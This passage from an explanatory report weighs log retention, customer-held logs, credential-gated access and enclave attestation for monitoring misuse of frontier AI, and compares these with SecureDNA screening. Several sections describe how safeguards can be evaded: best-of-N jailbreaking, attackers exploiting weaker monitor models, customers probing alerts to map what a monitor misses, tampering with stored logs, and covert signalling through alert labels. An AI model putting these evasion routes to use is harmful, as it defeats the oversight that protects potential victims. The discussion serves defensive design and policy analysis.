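Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so it isn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and discard it immediately. An anonymous credential would, by design, prevent the provider from linking these tasks.

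Stored text also helps people whom a classifier wrongly flags. At the error rates that Min and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, only about one flag in 300 might point to real misuse. A reviewer who can read the conversations can quickly dismiss most of the other 299, while a provider that sees only a flag has to ignore it or punish a customer who is probably innocent.

### Matching credentials to content

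Wybitul's proposal handles split-up projects differently, by refusing the pieces to unverified users. Experts would help the provider sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and the provider would decide what proof a user must supply for each category. In one example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, it refuses and tells the user which credential is needed. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before sending it.

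Somebody who wanted the pieces of a dangerous project would then need a real credential, not just clever wording. This part of the scheme doesn't need a long-lived log, because the system decides on each answer separately. But qualified people can have bad intentions, so a credential might not have stopped the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases.

Drawing up the categories would take a lot of work. Existing safety rules mostly cover whole organisms or compounds, so experts would have to break the relevant knowledge into pieces and estimate how often each piece is used for harmless work. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Some dangerous projects may be hard to divide this way, because ordinary research may need every piece.

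Commercial services can verify a user's identity for less than two dollars. Verification would give investigators a trail to follow and might deter some people. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's published usage data that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one of Anthropic's own filters wrongly refused about 0.5%. The share of queries requiring verification would probably be much higher in cybersecurity, because programmers routinely ask about software flaws.

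### A module that gives itself away

A provider could sort answers into categories by training a separate model for each set of permissions, but it might then have to maintain dozens of models. It could also use a second model to check the answers, as many providers already do. The second model is sometimes weaker than the one it monitors, because a strong one would cause delays, and attackers can exploit the difference in ability.

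Wybitul's more original idea is to classify queries by which parts of the model they activate. The provider would put most of the model's virology knowledge into a small expert module, which the model would activate to answer virology questions. A separate program would detect the activation, check the user's credentials, and stop the answer if the required one is missing. An attacker could try to get the model to answer without the module, but the model would then lack the knowledge the attacker wanted.

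To build such a model, the provider would first remove the sensitive knowledge from an ordinary model, then train a new model to imitate the cleaned one. During this training, examples about virology would change only the virology module, and the new model would learn to switch that module on only when writing about virology.

Wybitul calls this method "entirely theoretical" and adds that nobody had tested any of the three approaches for sorting answers into risk categories. Roland and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing evidence with their work on virology modules, but in their method the provider decides when the module is on. Wybitul's alarm depends on the model itself switching the module on and off correctly, even when someone is trying to confuse it.

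Identity services, biosafety certificates and output filters all exist, so a provider could build a rough version of the framework without the modules. Wybitul acknowledges that the framework would link people's real names to their requests, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that it could exclude legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Wybitul suggests approving those researchers manually in the meantime.

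### Trusted access so far

Providers have so far built simpler programmes, which vet customers and then give them access to a whole model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools that bases access on who the user is.

Anthropic uses vetting to decide how much of one model's capability a customer gets. The joint system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of the same new model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is on general sale, with extra safeguards that mostly concern cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is open only to approved partners. It went first to Project Glasswing (Quartz, 2026), a programme run in collaboration with the US government to make important software more secure. Glasswing's members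 can do defensive work that Fable's safeguards might block, and Anthropic doesn't have to guess from a prompt whether a user is a defender.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody, presumably because it couldn't tell which of its users were American. Lutkus (2026) reports in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that access to Fable returned on 1 July. If Anthropic had verified its users' identities, it could have kept serving its American customers. But it would also have had a list of its foreign users, which may concern people who worry about identity checks.

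### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The largest experiment with retention began three days before that order. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days, whether customers buy access directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models in November 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

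The retention requirement changed nothing for most users, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations and those of many businesses. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the provider won't keep prompts and answers after processing them. They could keep using older models on the old terms, but had to turn on retention to use Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* stresses that this overrode agreements companies had already negotiated. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for accessing AI models, Fable 5 appears as unavailable until the customer selects a setting called "provider_data_share". The stored data stays in Amazon's cloud.

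Anthropic gives several examples of attacks that a provider can detect only by looking at multiple requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A provider might catch crude versions of this by counting refusals, without storing any text. The other examples are espionage by governments and data extortion, in which criminals steal files and demand money. These make a stronger case for keeping content, because each step can look like ordinary technical work.

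Retention also gives Anthropic a second chance to catch misuse when a filter fails. Fable's filters are good but not perfect. Quartz reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many forbidden requests, without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a first round of testing.

Under the rule, none of Anthropic's staff can read the data by default. Automated systems scan the conversations, and if they flag one, someone from a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data.

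After 30 days the system deletes the data automatically, unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* puts the limit for flagged content at two years under Anthropic's general policy. A wrong flag can therefore harm the virology laboratory. A classifier is likely to flag its questions about mutations that weaken a vaccine, and its unpublished findings could then stay on file long after the 30 days.

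In a risk report published in August 2026, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its retention policy would be unpopular with customers and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests. Its willingness to take that risk makes it harder to dismiss the safety argument as a cover for collecting data.

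### Customers who could not accept it

Many banks, hospitals and law firms, which are among the customers providers have least reason to suspect, could not use the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that storing proprietary data conflicted with their privacy rules and with European data protection law. Even Microsoft, which sells access to Fable, restricted its own staff's use of it.

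Lutkus, an attorney writing on a security company's website, explains that lawyers have to keep clients' communications confidential and that their professional rules also require them to understand the risks of the technology they use. A lawyer who pastes a privileged document into Fable puts a copy on someone else's server for a month, where a reviewer might read it if a classifier flags it. Restrictions on reviewers make this less likely, but Lutkus points out that the document is still stored.

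OpenAI sided with business customers, for whom it was also competing, when it promised in August to keep offering them zero retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes its argument that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' own security duties and can break promises they have made to the people they serve.

The ARC Prize Foundation refused for a different reason. It runs reasoning tests for AI models and keeps some of the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed those questions. A promise not to train on the data was not enough, because the questions' value, like that of the laboratory's unpublished mutations, depends on nobody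 else having a copy.

Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic loosened it. Retention for 30 days remains the default, although press reports called the change a reversal. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work until Anthropic finishes rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers store the logs themselves. The company's description of this exemption names only the Fable models. Partners who use Mythos apparently still have to accept retention, so Anthropic has not replaced retention with vetting even for the customers it has vetted most carefully.

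### Thieves and courts

A stored log can also reach people neither the provider nor the customer intended. A thief who breaks in during the month gets the text, however strict the provider's rules for its own reviewers. With zero retention, a thief would have to intercept requests as they arrived.

Courts can obtain a provider's logs by legal order. In 2025 the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs in a copyright suit asked a court to make OpenAI keep all user content indefinitely, in case it contained useful evidence. The court ordered the company to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and businesses that used OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. Businesses with such an agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their chats to preserve. The software developer Simon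 Willison records that the obligation ended on 9 October 2025, with some exceptions.

None of those users had done anything to attract a court's attention. Anthropic's 30-day rule has the same weakness, because it exempts data that the law requires the company to keep, and a single order could extend retention from a month to years. Anthropic also handles government and police requests for data. For someone who wants to catch a criminal afterwards, that access is one reason to keep logs. The laboratory has to consider that a rival in a patent dispute might one day use a legal demand to get them too.

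### What stored logs have caught

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how much misuse a provider can find in the logs that it would miss by checking each request separately. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had seen attackers take over a customer's account or API key (the password the customer's software uses to call the model) and use it against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

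This is a good argument to put to a bank, because the bank would be the victim. But it is unclear how many attacks "several" means, out of how many in total, and how much the content mattered. Someone using a stolen key may stand out by working at odd hours or sending far more requests than usual, and a provider can notice that without keeping any text.

The same report describes a case in which stored text was useful even though it revealed no crime. From May 2025 to April 2026, a fault kept Anthropic's biology filters from blocking anything on the platforms where outside contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges there during that time. The fault also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious cases to review. It ran a newer model over the stored transcripts instead. Excluding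 deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

Without transcripts, Anthropic could only have guessed what happened in those eleven months. The discovery made the company suspect "other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and stored text would let it check for those too. But the review worked because the transcripts went back much further than 30 days. If the contractors' platforms had followed the rule for Fable, a review in April 2026 would have covered only the final month.

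Anthropic also argued that the fault had probably done little harm, because serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. If so, a provider needs to connect requests, and keeping logs for 30 days may not be enough. The log would never hold all of a three-month project at once unless something in it was flagged early.

Anthropic's reports on misuse offer weaker support. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to extort several organisations in different countries within a short time. The operation got past whatever checks applied to single requests. Anthropic later disrupted it, but that doesn't establish that stored logs exposed it. The operation also took place the year before the 30-day rule.

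Anthropic's September 2026 threat report (Anthropic, 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, and the company had found no malicious activity on its new models, Fable and Mythos. The new models' safeguards may have worked, criminals may have chosen models with fewer safeguards, or the monitoring may have missed something. None of the reported cases shows the 30-day rule catching anyone.

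Anthropic's evidence supports keeping logs in general better than it supports overriding the agreements of banks and hospitals. If the company caught the stolen keys on its older models, it used logs it was already allowed to keep. Anthropic could reply that it cannot find such attacks among customers with zero retention, since by its own account they show up only in logs.

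## The case for letting software read while staff cannot

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced similar compromises between storing customers' prompts and deleting them immediately. The customer stores the text, and the provider's software searches it for patterns across many requests, but the provider's staff do not read it. If the software finds a problem, it produces a safety signal, a short label such as the problem's type and severity.

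Letting software read queries while staff cannot would ease most of the virology laboratory's worries. A curious employee, a thief or a court would find much less at a provider that kept no text. The software could still compare requests, and it would be much faster than a classifier running under encryption. Businesses already monitor their own staff, and Anthropic found that many of them accepted automated monitoring as long as any human reviewers were their own people.

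### One request through Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system is called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Suppose the laboratory has zero data retention and adds PSP to it. OpenAI requires such customers to set up storage that they control. A prompt about the mutations would then go through five stages:

1. OpenAI's servers run the model on the prompt as usual, and the existing automated checks judge this one exchange.
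2. The prompt and the answer go into the laboratory's storage, and OpenAI keeps no copy.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine the exchange together with related ones.
4. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity. The laboratory receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides from the label whether to act. The laboratory can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can send OpenAI some of the text.

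The last stage could be awkward for the laboratory, because "Biology, high severity" describes a vaccine project and an attack on the vaccine equally well. OpenAI would know that the account belongs to a real laboratory, which should help. If that weren't enough, the laboratory might have to show OpenAI the mutations it had been trying to hide.

OpenAI does not state in its announcement or developer guide how long customers must keep the text, or which exchanges the monitor examines under zero retention. It normally keeps its own abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Under a related arrangement where it stores the text itself, OpenAI may keep the requests its classifiers flag and a sample of the others.

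Sampling would weaken the monitor against people who split a project into many requests. In the previous section's example, twenty suspicious requests together raised the chance that the sender was an attacker to about 91%. If none of the twenty triggered a classifier and the provider sampled one request in ten, it would keep about two of them, which would raise the chance only to about 1 in 25,000.

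In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text and the customer controls the encryption keys. Such keys usually work in two layers, and OpenAI describes this method for other data it stores for businesses. A data key encrypts the text, and a master key, which stays with the customer, encrypts the data key. To read the text, OpenAI's systems send the encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which decrypts and returns it. The customer can cut off access by refusing the next request, but while the software is reading, both the data key and the text are on OpenAI's machines.

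OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models after giving written notice. It may move the customer to Private Retention with PSP (formerly Eyes Off). OpenAI then stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, but nobody reads them unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead use Safety Retention, which lets staff read whatever the classifiers flag. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web, and zero retention never applied to those.

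### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) at the start of September 2026 as an alternative to its 30-day retention rule. The laboratory would query Claude as usual, and the exchange would be stored in the laboratory's account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with the laboratory's own keys. Anthropic's software would read a rolling window of recent traffic there, looking for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

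Under EFS, the alert goes to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review it. If the laboratory's questions about weakening a vaccine set off the monitor, its own biosafety officer would look into them. That officer is probably better placed than a reviewer at an AI company to recognise vaccine research, and may already know about the project. Banks made a similar argument to Anthropic, that their own reviewers are already cleared to read confidential material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out a disadvantage, which is that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. That work will be tedious if only about one flag in 300 is correct, as in the earlier calculation for Llama Guard.

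Customers opt in separately to using their own storage, using their own keys, and having review fully automated. A customer that chose only its own storage would keep its logs in its own account but would not rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic does not give the length of the rolling window in its announcement. The Stack reports that customers will keep the data under their own retention policies. Unless Anthropic sets a minimum retention period, a customer could delete everything after a day and leave the monitor with little to compare.

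The rollout was apparently still under way in late November. Customers apply through a form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which does not guarantee access. The company aimed to make the system broadly available in the autumn, and on 26 November a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), still described this as a goal for later in the season. In the meantime, Anthropic can't compare requests over time for customers that use Fable with zero retention.

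| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The customer's own, with a version on OpenAI's servers in development in August | The customer's own cloud account, if it opts in |
| Keys | The customer controls them | The customer controls them, if it opts in |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer sees all of it, and OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer's staff, if it opts for fully automated review |
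| Suspected child abuse images | OpenAI keeps them for staff to review | The announcement mentions no exception |
| Other exceptions | OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention | The announcement lists none |

OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse when customers upload them. If its classifier flags an image, the company keeps it for a person to review, even under zero retention. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse images, and OpenAI says other frontier providers have the same duty, so Anthropic presumably needs some exception too.

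Before Anthropic announced EFS, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia compared Anthropic and OpenAI in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In Gogia's view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI with EFS, which lets the customer hold both the case and the alert.

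### The monitor has to decrypt

OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot see the text, but its systems still read it when the model answers and when the monitor checks for patterns. Encrypting stored text with the customer's keys protects it from a thief who copies the files, but not from someone who controls the software that OpenAI uses to read them.

Under OpenAI's Private Retention terms, people do not review the logs "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI must therefore have some way to let a person read them, so the barrier is a rule about who may look. The exception for abuse images also works because a classifier can pass an image to a person. Anthropic warns EFS customers that their cloud company may charge for data leaving its storage ("data egress"), which suggests that Anthropic's monitor reads at least some of the text outside the customer's account.

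A narrow signal limits what the provider's staff learn only if the labels mean what the provider says they mean. Suppose each alert carries one of 64 labels, from 16 categories and 4 levels of severity. Someone who rewrote the monitor could use the labels to report which mutation a prompt mentions. Three alerts have 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 possible combinations, enough to identify any one of the 19,000 single mutations in the earlier example.

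An employee who did this would be breaking the company's promises, and would probably need colleagues to miss or approve the change. That is much better protection than an open log. But Gogia told CBINEWS that such a system is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. A customer that wants more than the provider's word must be able to check which software is reading its text.

### Enclaves and attestation

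Enclaves make this check possible. In a typical design, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even an administrator with full control of the machine's other software should see only scrambled data. The customer then checks the enclave before sending anything:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it. The result is called a measurement, and changing a single character of the software gives a different one.
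2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the public key. This signed statement is the attestation, and the chip's maker vouches for the signing key.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

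Enclaves are fast enough for large models. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests.

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference, which runs its models in enclaves, with a small group of customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The product does not use the homomorphic or multiparty methods that cryptographers call private inference. 凤凰网 reports that it is in alpha and has no published price, and that OpenAI offers it with PSP in a package for businesses.

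Private Inference would protect the first stage of the laboratory's request, when the model reads the prompt. The monitor would need the same protection, because otherwise OpenAI could read text in the third stage that was hidden from it in the first. OpenAI's August announcement and developer guide do not mention attestation of the monitor, but the company is at least considering it. Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that enclaves and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access to the data.

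### Apple's published software log

Attestation lets a customer verify that a server is running software with a certain measurement, but not that the software is trustworthy. A provider could also run a trustworthy version for most customers and a different one for the laboratory. The verifiable OPRF had the same problem, since a provider could use different keys for different customers, and a public record helps here too.

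Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the company described in a 2024 security article of the same name, is probably the best-known example. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the measurement of every production version of the server software in a public log, and cannot remove entries undetected. The phone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches software in the log. A secret version would therefore either fail the phone's check or leave a public record. Apple also promises to publish the software within 90 days so that outside researchers can inspect it.

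Apple's servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. The phone hides whose request it is by using a single-use token that Apple has blind-signed and by connecting through another company's relay. This makes it hard to target a particular person. An attacker who took over one server in a thousand might see roughly one request in a thousand, but couldn't direct a chosen person's requests to the compromised servers.

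Private Cloud Compute can avoid keeping requests or records of who sent them because it does not look for misuse across requests. A monitor for dual-use capabilities has to keep some information because, as Gogia puts it, a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. The monitor also has to link related requests, which Apple's tokens prevent.

A provider could combine Apple's checks with the laboratory's own storage. The text would stay encrypted, and the laboratory's key service would release the data key only to an enclave whose measurement is on an approved list. The enclave would decrypt the text, look for patterns, output a label and erase its memory. Amazon's key service can already apply such a rule to Amazon's own enclaves. The rule would let the laboratory stop OpenAI or Anthropic from replacing the monitor without its knowledge.

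### Who approves a new monitor

A provider has to update its monitor often because attackers keep finding new ways past it. If every customer had to approve every update, a bank might take weeks to review one that the provider wanted to install the same afternoon, and a customer that wanted to misuse the model could reject any update that might catch it. The provider would probably have to set a deadline for each update and cut off customers that hadn't accepted it by then.

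Customers also need someone to inspect the software they are approving. Apple can publish its software because the software does not rely on hiding detection rules from users. A monitor partly relies on this secrecy, since an attacker with a copy could privately practice evading it. The provider could publish only the software's measurement and let an independent auditor inspect the software under a confidentiality agreement.

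Even an auditor could not read a classifier's weights and be sure what it will flag. It is much easier to check the small program that sends the result out of the enclave. The auditor could confirm that this program sends one of 64 labels and at most one alert a day for each customer. Each alert can carry 6 bits of information, whatever the classifier is really looking for. At that rate, a dishonest monitor would need three days to leak one mutation and would take years to leak a long document. (The program would also have to send alerts at a fixed time, since the time of an alert can carry information too.)

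Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges for these designs, along with appeals and incidents. After its biology filters failed on contractors' platforms, Anthropic could at least run a newer model over the old transcripts. With EFS, it could probably run a newer monitor over whatever customers still stored. But if those customers had chosen fully automated review, they would have to read the flagged exchanges themselves, and Anthropic would depend on them to report what had gone wrong.

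### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave is meant to keep out someone who controls a machine's software, but attacks published in 2025 show that someone who can also open the machine may get in. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues connected a device costing about 50 dollars between the processor and its memory and defeated protections made by both Intel and AMD. In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues extracted the secret key that an Intel server uses for attestation from a similar position. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this kind of attack to newer memory and to Intel's and AMD's more recent enclaves, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars.

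A stolen attestation key is especially serious because its holder can sign a false statement that a server is running the approved monitor. The laboratory's key service would accept the signature and release the data key. Chuang and colleagues also showed that stolen keys could undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many large models.

Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind. They expect data centres to keep intruders away from the machines. That answer is reasonable for a customer that trusts its cloud host and fears hackers, but weaker when the enclave is also supposed to keep out the host.

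Even with these attacks, spying on queries is much harder than reading an ordinary log. A curious employee at an AI company would have to enter a data centre and fit a device to the right server without anyone noticing. If the company rents its servers, its staff may have no access to the building. A government that could compel the host to cooperate would find it easier. Apple photographs its servers' components in detail before sealing them, to make tampering harder, and none of the three papers reports an attack on those servers.

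### When the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses an API key stolen from a bank, the bank wants to know at once and can cancel the key. Alerts also work when an employee misuses a company's account, as long as someone else reads them.

If the customer is planning an attack, EFS warns the attacker. Suppose a front company that has passed Anthropic's eligibility check divides a dangerous project into twenty pieces. It sends a few, waits to see whether an alert arrives, and changes its approach if one does. After enough attempts, it will have a fair idea of what the monitor misses. Filters on single requests still apply, since Anthropic states that EFS does not change the model's behaviour, but EFS is supposed to catch projects that those filters cannot recognise.

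PSP has the same weakness, because the customer gets the full alert. But OpenAI also gets the label, so it can notice ten high-severity alerts on one account and suspend that account. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it receives even a count of the alerts it sends to customers. Without that count, it would have little reason to suspect the front company.

The attacker also controls the storage, and could delete incriminating exchanges or replace them with harmless ones before the monitor reads them. The provider could detect this with a hash chain. After the first exchange, it would hash the text together with a random number stored alongside it. After the second, it would hash the previous result together with the new exchange, and so on. The provider would keep only the latest hash, typically 32 bytes. The monitor could later recompute the chain from the customer's storage,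 and if any exchange was missing or altered, the result wouldn't match the provider's hash. This check would reveal the tampering but couldn't recover the original text. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a check in its announcement.

Two front companies could each do half of the project. Each would have its own storage and keys, so the monitor would have to carry some information about one customer's text to where it reads the other's in order to connect the halves. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as one of the risks PSP should help to detect, and PSP has to do this without leaking one customer's secrets into another's alerts.

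If OpenAI becomes suspicious, it can ask the customer for its records, but an attacker will refuse or send only the innocent ones. OpenAI can also impose Safety Retention and have staff read what the classifiers flag from then on. But it must give written notice first, so the attacker has time to delete the old logs and leave. To guard against hostile customers, both companies therefore still depend heavily on deciding whom to admit.

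## Can danger be recognised in a request nobody reads?

Supporters of the five positions disagree about whether a provider can tell that a request is dangerous when nobody reads it. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends a company a DNA sequence, and the company posts back the molecule. The sequence may be a trade secret but also may be part of a virus. Since late 2022, a free system called SecureDNA has let these companies check orders against a list of hazards without seeing the list or revealing the orders to the people who run it.

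The company itself usually knows the sequence, because it has to make the DNA. But a laboratory can buy a benchtop machine and make DNA on its own premises, and then no outsider sees the sequence.

### Screening one order

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Suppose a customer orders a gene of 1,000 letters.

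1. Software at the DNA company cuts the sequence into overlapping windows. Letters 1 to 30 make one window, letters 2 to 31 make the next, and so on, which gives 971 windows of 30 letters. The software does the same with windows of 42 letters. It also translates the sequence into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and cuts the result into windows of 20.
2. It hashes each window and blinds the hash with a random power, as in the basic OPRF.
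3. It sends the blinded hashes to several key servers. Each server holds a share of a secret key and raises the hashes to a power based on that share.
4. The software multiplies the servers' answers together and removes the blinding, which leaves a keyed hash of each window.
5. It sends the keyed hashes to a database that contains keyed hashes of known hazards, made in the same way. The database looks for exact matches and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A benchtop machine has to obey this answer, while a DNA company can treat it as advice.

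A hash without a key would not protect anybody. There are about 10¹⁸ possible 30-letter windows, and a good graphics card can compute perhaps ten billion hashes a second. A thief with a copy of the database could try every window in about four years on one card, or in a day or two on a thousand. Starting with the genomes of known viruses would be much quicker. With a keyed hash, the thief would need the key servers' help for every guess.

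The windows are short because people can join short pieces of DNA together. Baum and colleagues report that conventional screening typically examines stretches of at least 200 letters. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires screening of stretches as short as 50. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, objected that a terrorist could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy also binds only researchers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap.

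If nothing matches, the database's operator learns the order's length and little else. It may also notice that two customers' orders share a window, because the same window always produces the same keyed hash until the key changes. The DNA company gets a signed receipt showing how many windows it screened, when, and against which version of the list. It can use the receipt to defend itself if somebody later misuses the DNA.

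### Several servers, one key

Anyone with the whole key could hash every possible window and uncover both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits the key among servers using Shamir secret sharing. As with the line in Crapis and Buterin's scheme, the secret is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each server gets one other point on the curve. Recovering the secret takes a set number of points, and any fewer reveal nothing about it.

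In the toy example from the first section, the key is 7. If any two of three servers should be able to do the job, the curve is a straight line. Suppose it starts at 7 and rises by 6 at each step, with numbers wrapping round at 11. The three servers then hold 2, 8 and 3. The key is twice the first share minus the second, or 4 − 8 = −4, which wraps round to 7.

The servers never do this calculation with the key itself. Suppose the company sends the blinded value 12. The first server raises it to the power 4, twice its share, and gets 13. The second raises it to the power −8, which counts as 3, and gets 3. The company multiplies the answers to get 39 and keeps the remainder after division by 23, which is 16. A single server with the whole key, 7, would have returned the same value, but here no machine has held that key. The company can now remove the blinding.

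In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers are enough for screening, so it continues if two go offline. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief who steals one share before a replacement and two after it cannot combine them.

A dishonest server could still do harm by returning a wrong answer, because the hash of a dangerous window would then match nothing on the list. The company could demand a zero-knowledge proof with every answer, but this would give the servers much more work. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, describes a check that needs less computation, and SecureDNA has adopted it. The company adds one dummy value to each batch, chosen so that it knows in advance what the product of all the answers should be.

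In the toy group, everyone knows that 2 raised to the secret key is 13. The company picks a random power, say 3, and raises both numbers to it, which gives 8 and 12, so 8 raised to the secret key must be 12. If its two real windows hash to 3 and 9, their product is 27, which counts as 4, so it adds a dummy value of 2 to bring the product to 8. It blinds all three values and sends them. The correct answers for 3, 9 and 2 are 2, 4 and 13, and their product is 104, which counts as 12. A wrong answer would almost certainly change the product, and the servers can't tell which value is the dummy. In tests the check added less than 5% to the computation.

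### Keeping the hazard list secret

SecureDNA hides the list for two reasons. Would-be terrorists could use a public list of newly discovered threats to learn where to look. The list also includes some mutated versions of each hazard, and anyone who knew which ones were listed could choose a version that was missing.

Nobody can test a guess without the key servers, so rate limits on those servers protect the list. The prototype could screen 10 billion letters a year. At that speed, trying every possible 30-letter window would take more than 100 million years.

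An attacker with a particular virus in mind needs far fewer guesses. A 42-letter window has 126 variants that differ by one letter, 7,749 that differ by two, and about 310,000 that differ by three. A very large DNA company may screen 800 million letters a day, so a limit high enough for its ordinary business also allows this kind of probing. SecureDNA therefore changes its selection of variants from time to time and watches for unusual patterns of matches.

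Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, mostly from two American universities, examined these protections in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They found that the DNA company could check that it had reached a genuine server, but the server could not be sure which company was contacting it. A corrupted server could therefore pose as an honest company and use up that company's quota by searching the list.

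Sherman and colleagues rated the risk as low. An attacker would first have to get a company to connect to a corrupted server, and SecureDNA's staff would probably notice the extra traffic. Version 1.1.0 of the software includes the reviewers' correction, about five lines of code. The reviewers also found that companies wrote their own rate limits into the credentials they presented. SecureDNA's team replied that it relied mainly on monitoring, using software the reviewers had not seen. The servers now apply their own limits.

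The reviewers thought SecureDNA's blinding protected customers' orders well, even if the encrypted connection around it failed. SecureDNA did worse at counting calls, which sounds easier than hiding requests. An AI provider that copied the design would need to put as much care into its accounts and quotas as into its cryptography.

### Permission to order a listed sequence

Laboratories that study dangerous viruses need to order their DNA, so SecureDNA has a system of exemptions. The virology laboratory would list the viruses it works with, and its biosafety officer would approve the list with a digital signature, creating an exemption token. The officer's authority to do this comes from the SecureDNA Foundation through a national body. When a member of the laboratory orders DNA, the token goes to the database along with the hashed windows, and the database ignores matches with the approved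 viruses. The researcher also needs a one-time code or a physical security key, which costs 20 to 30 dollars.

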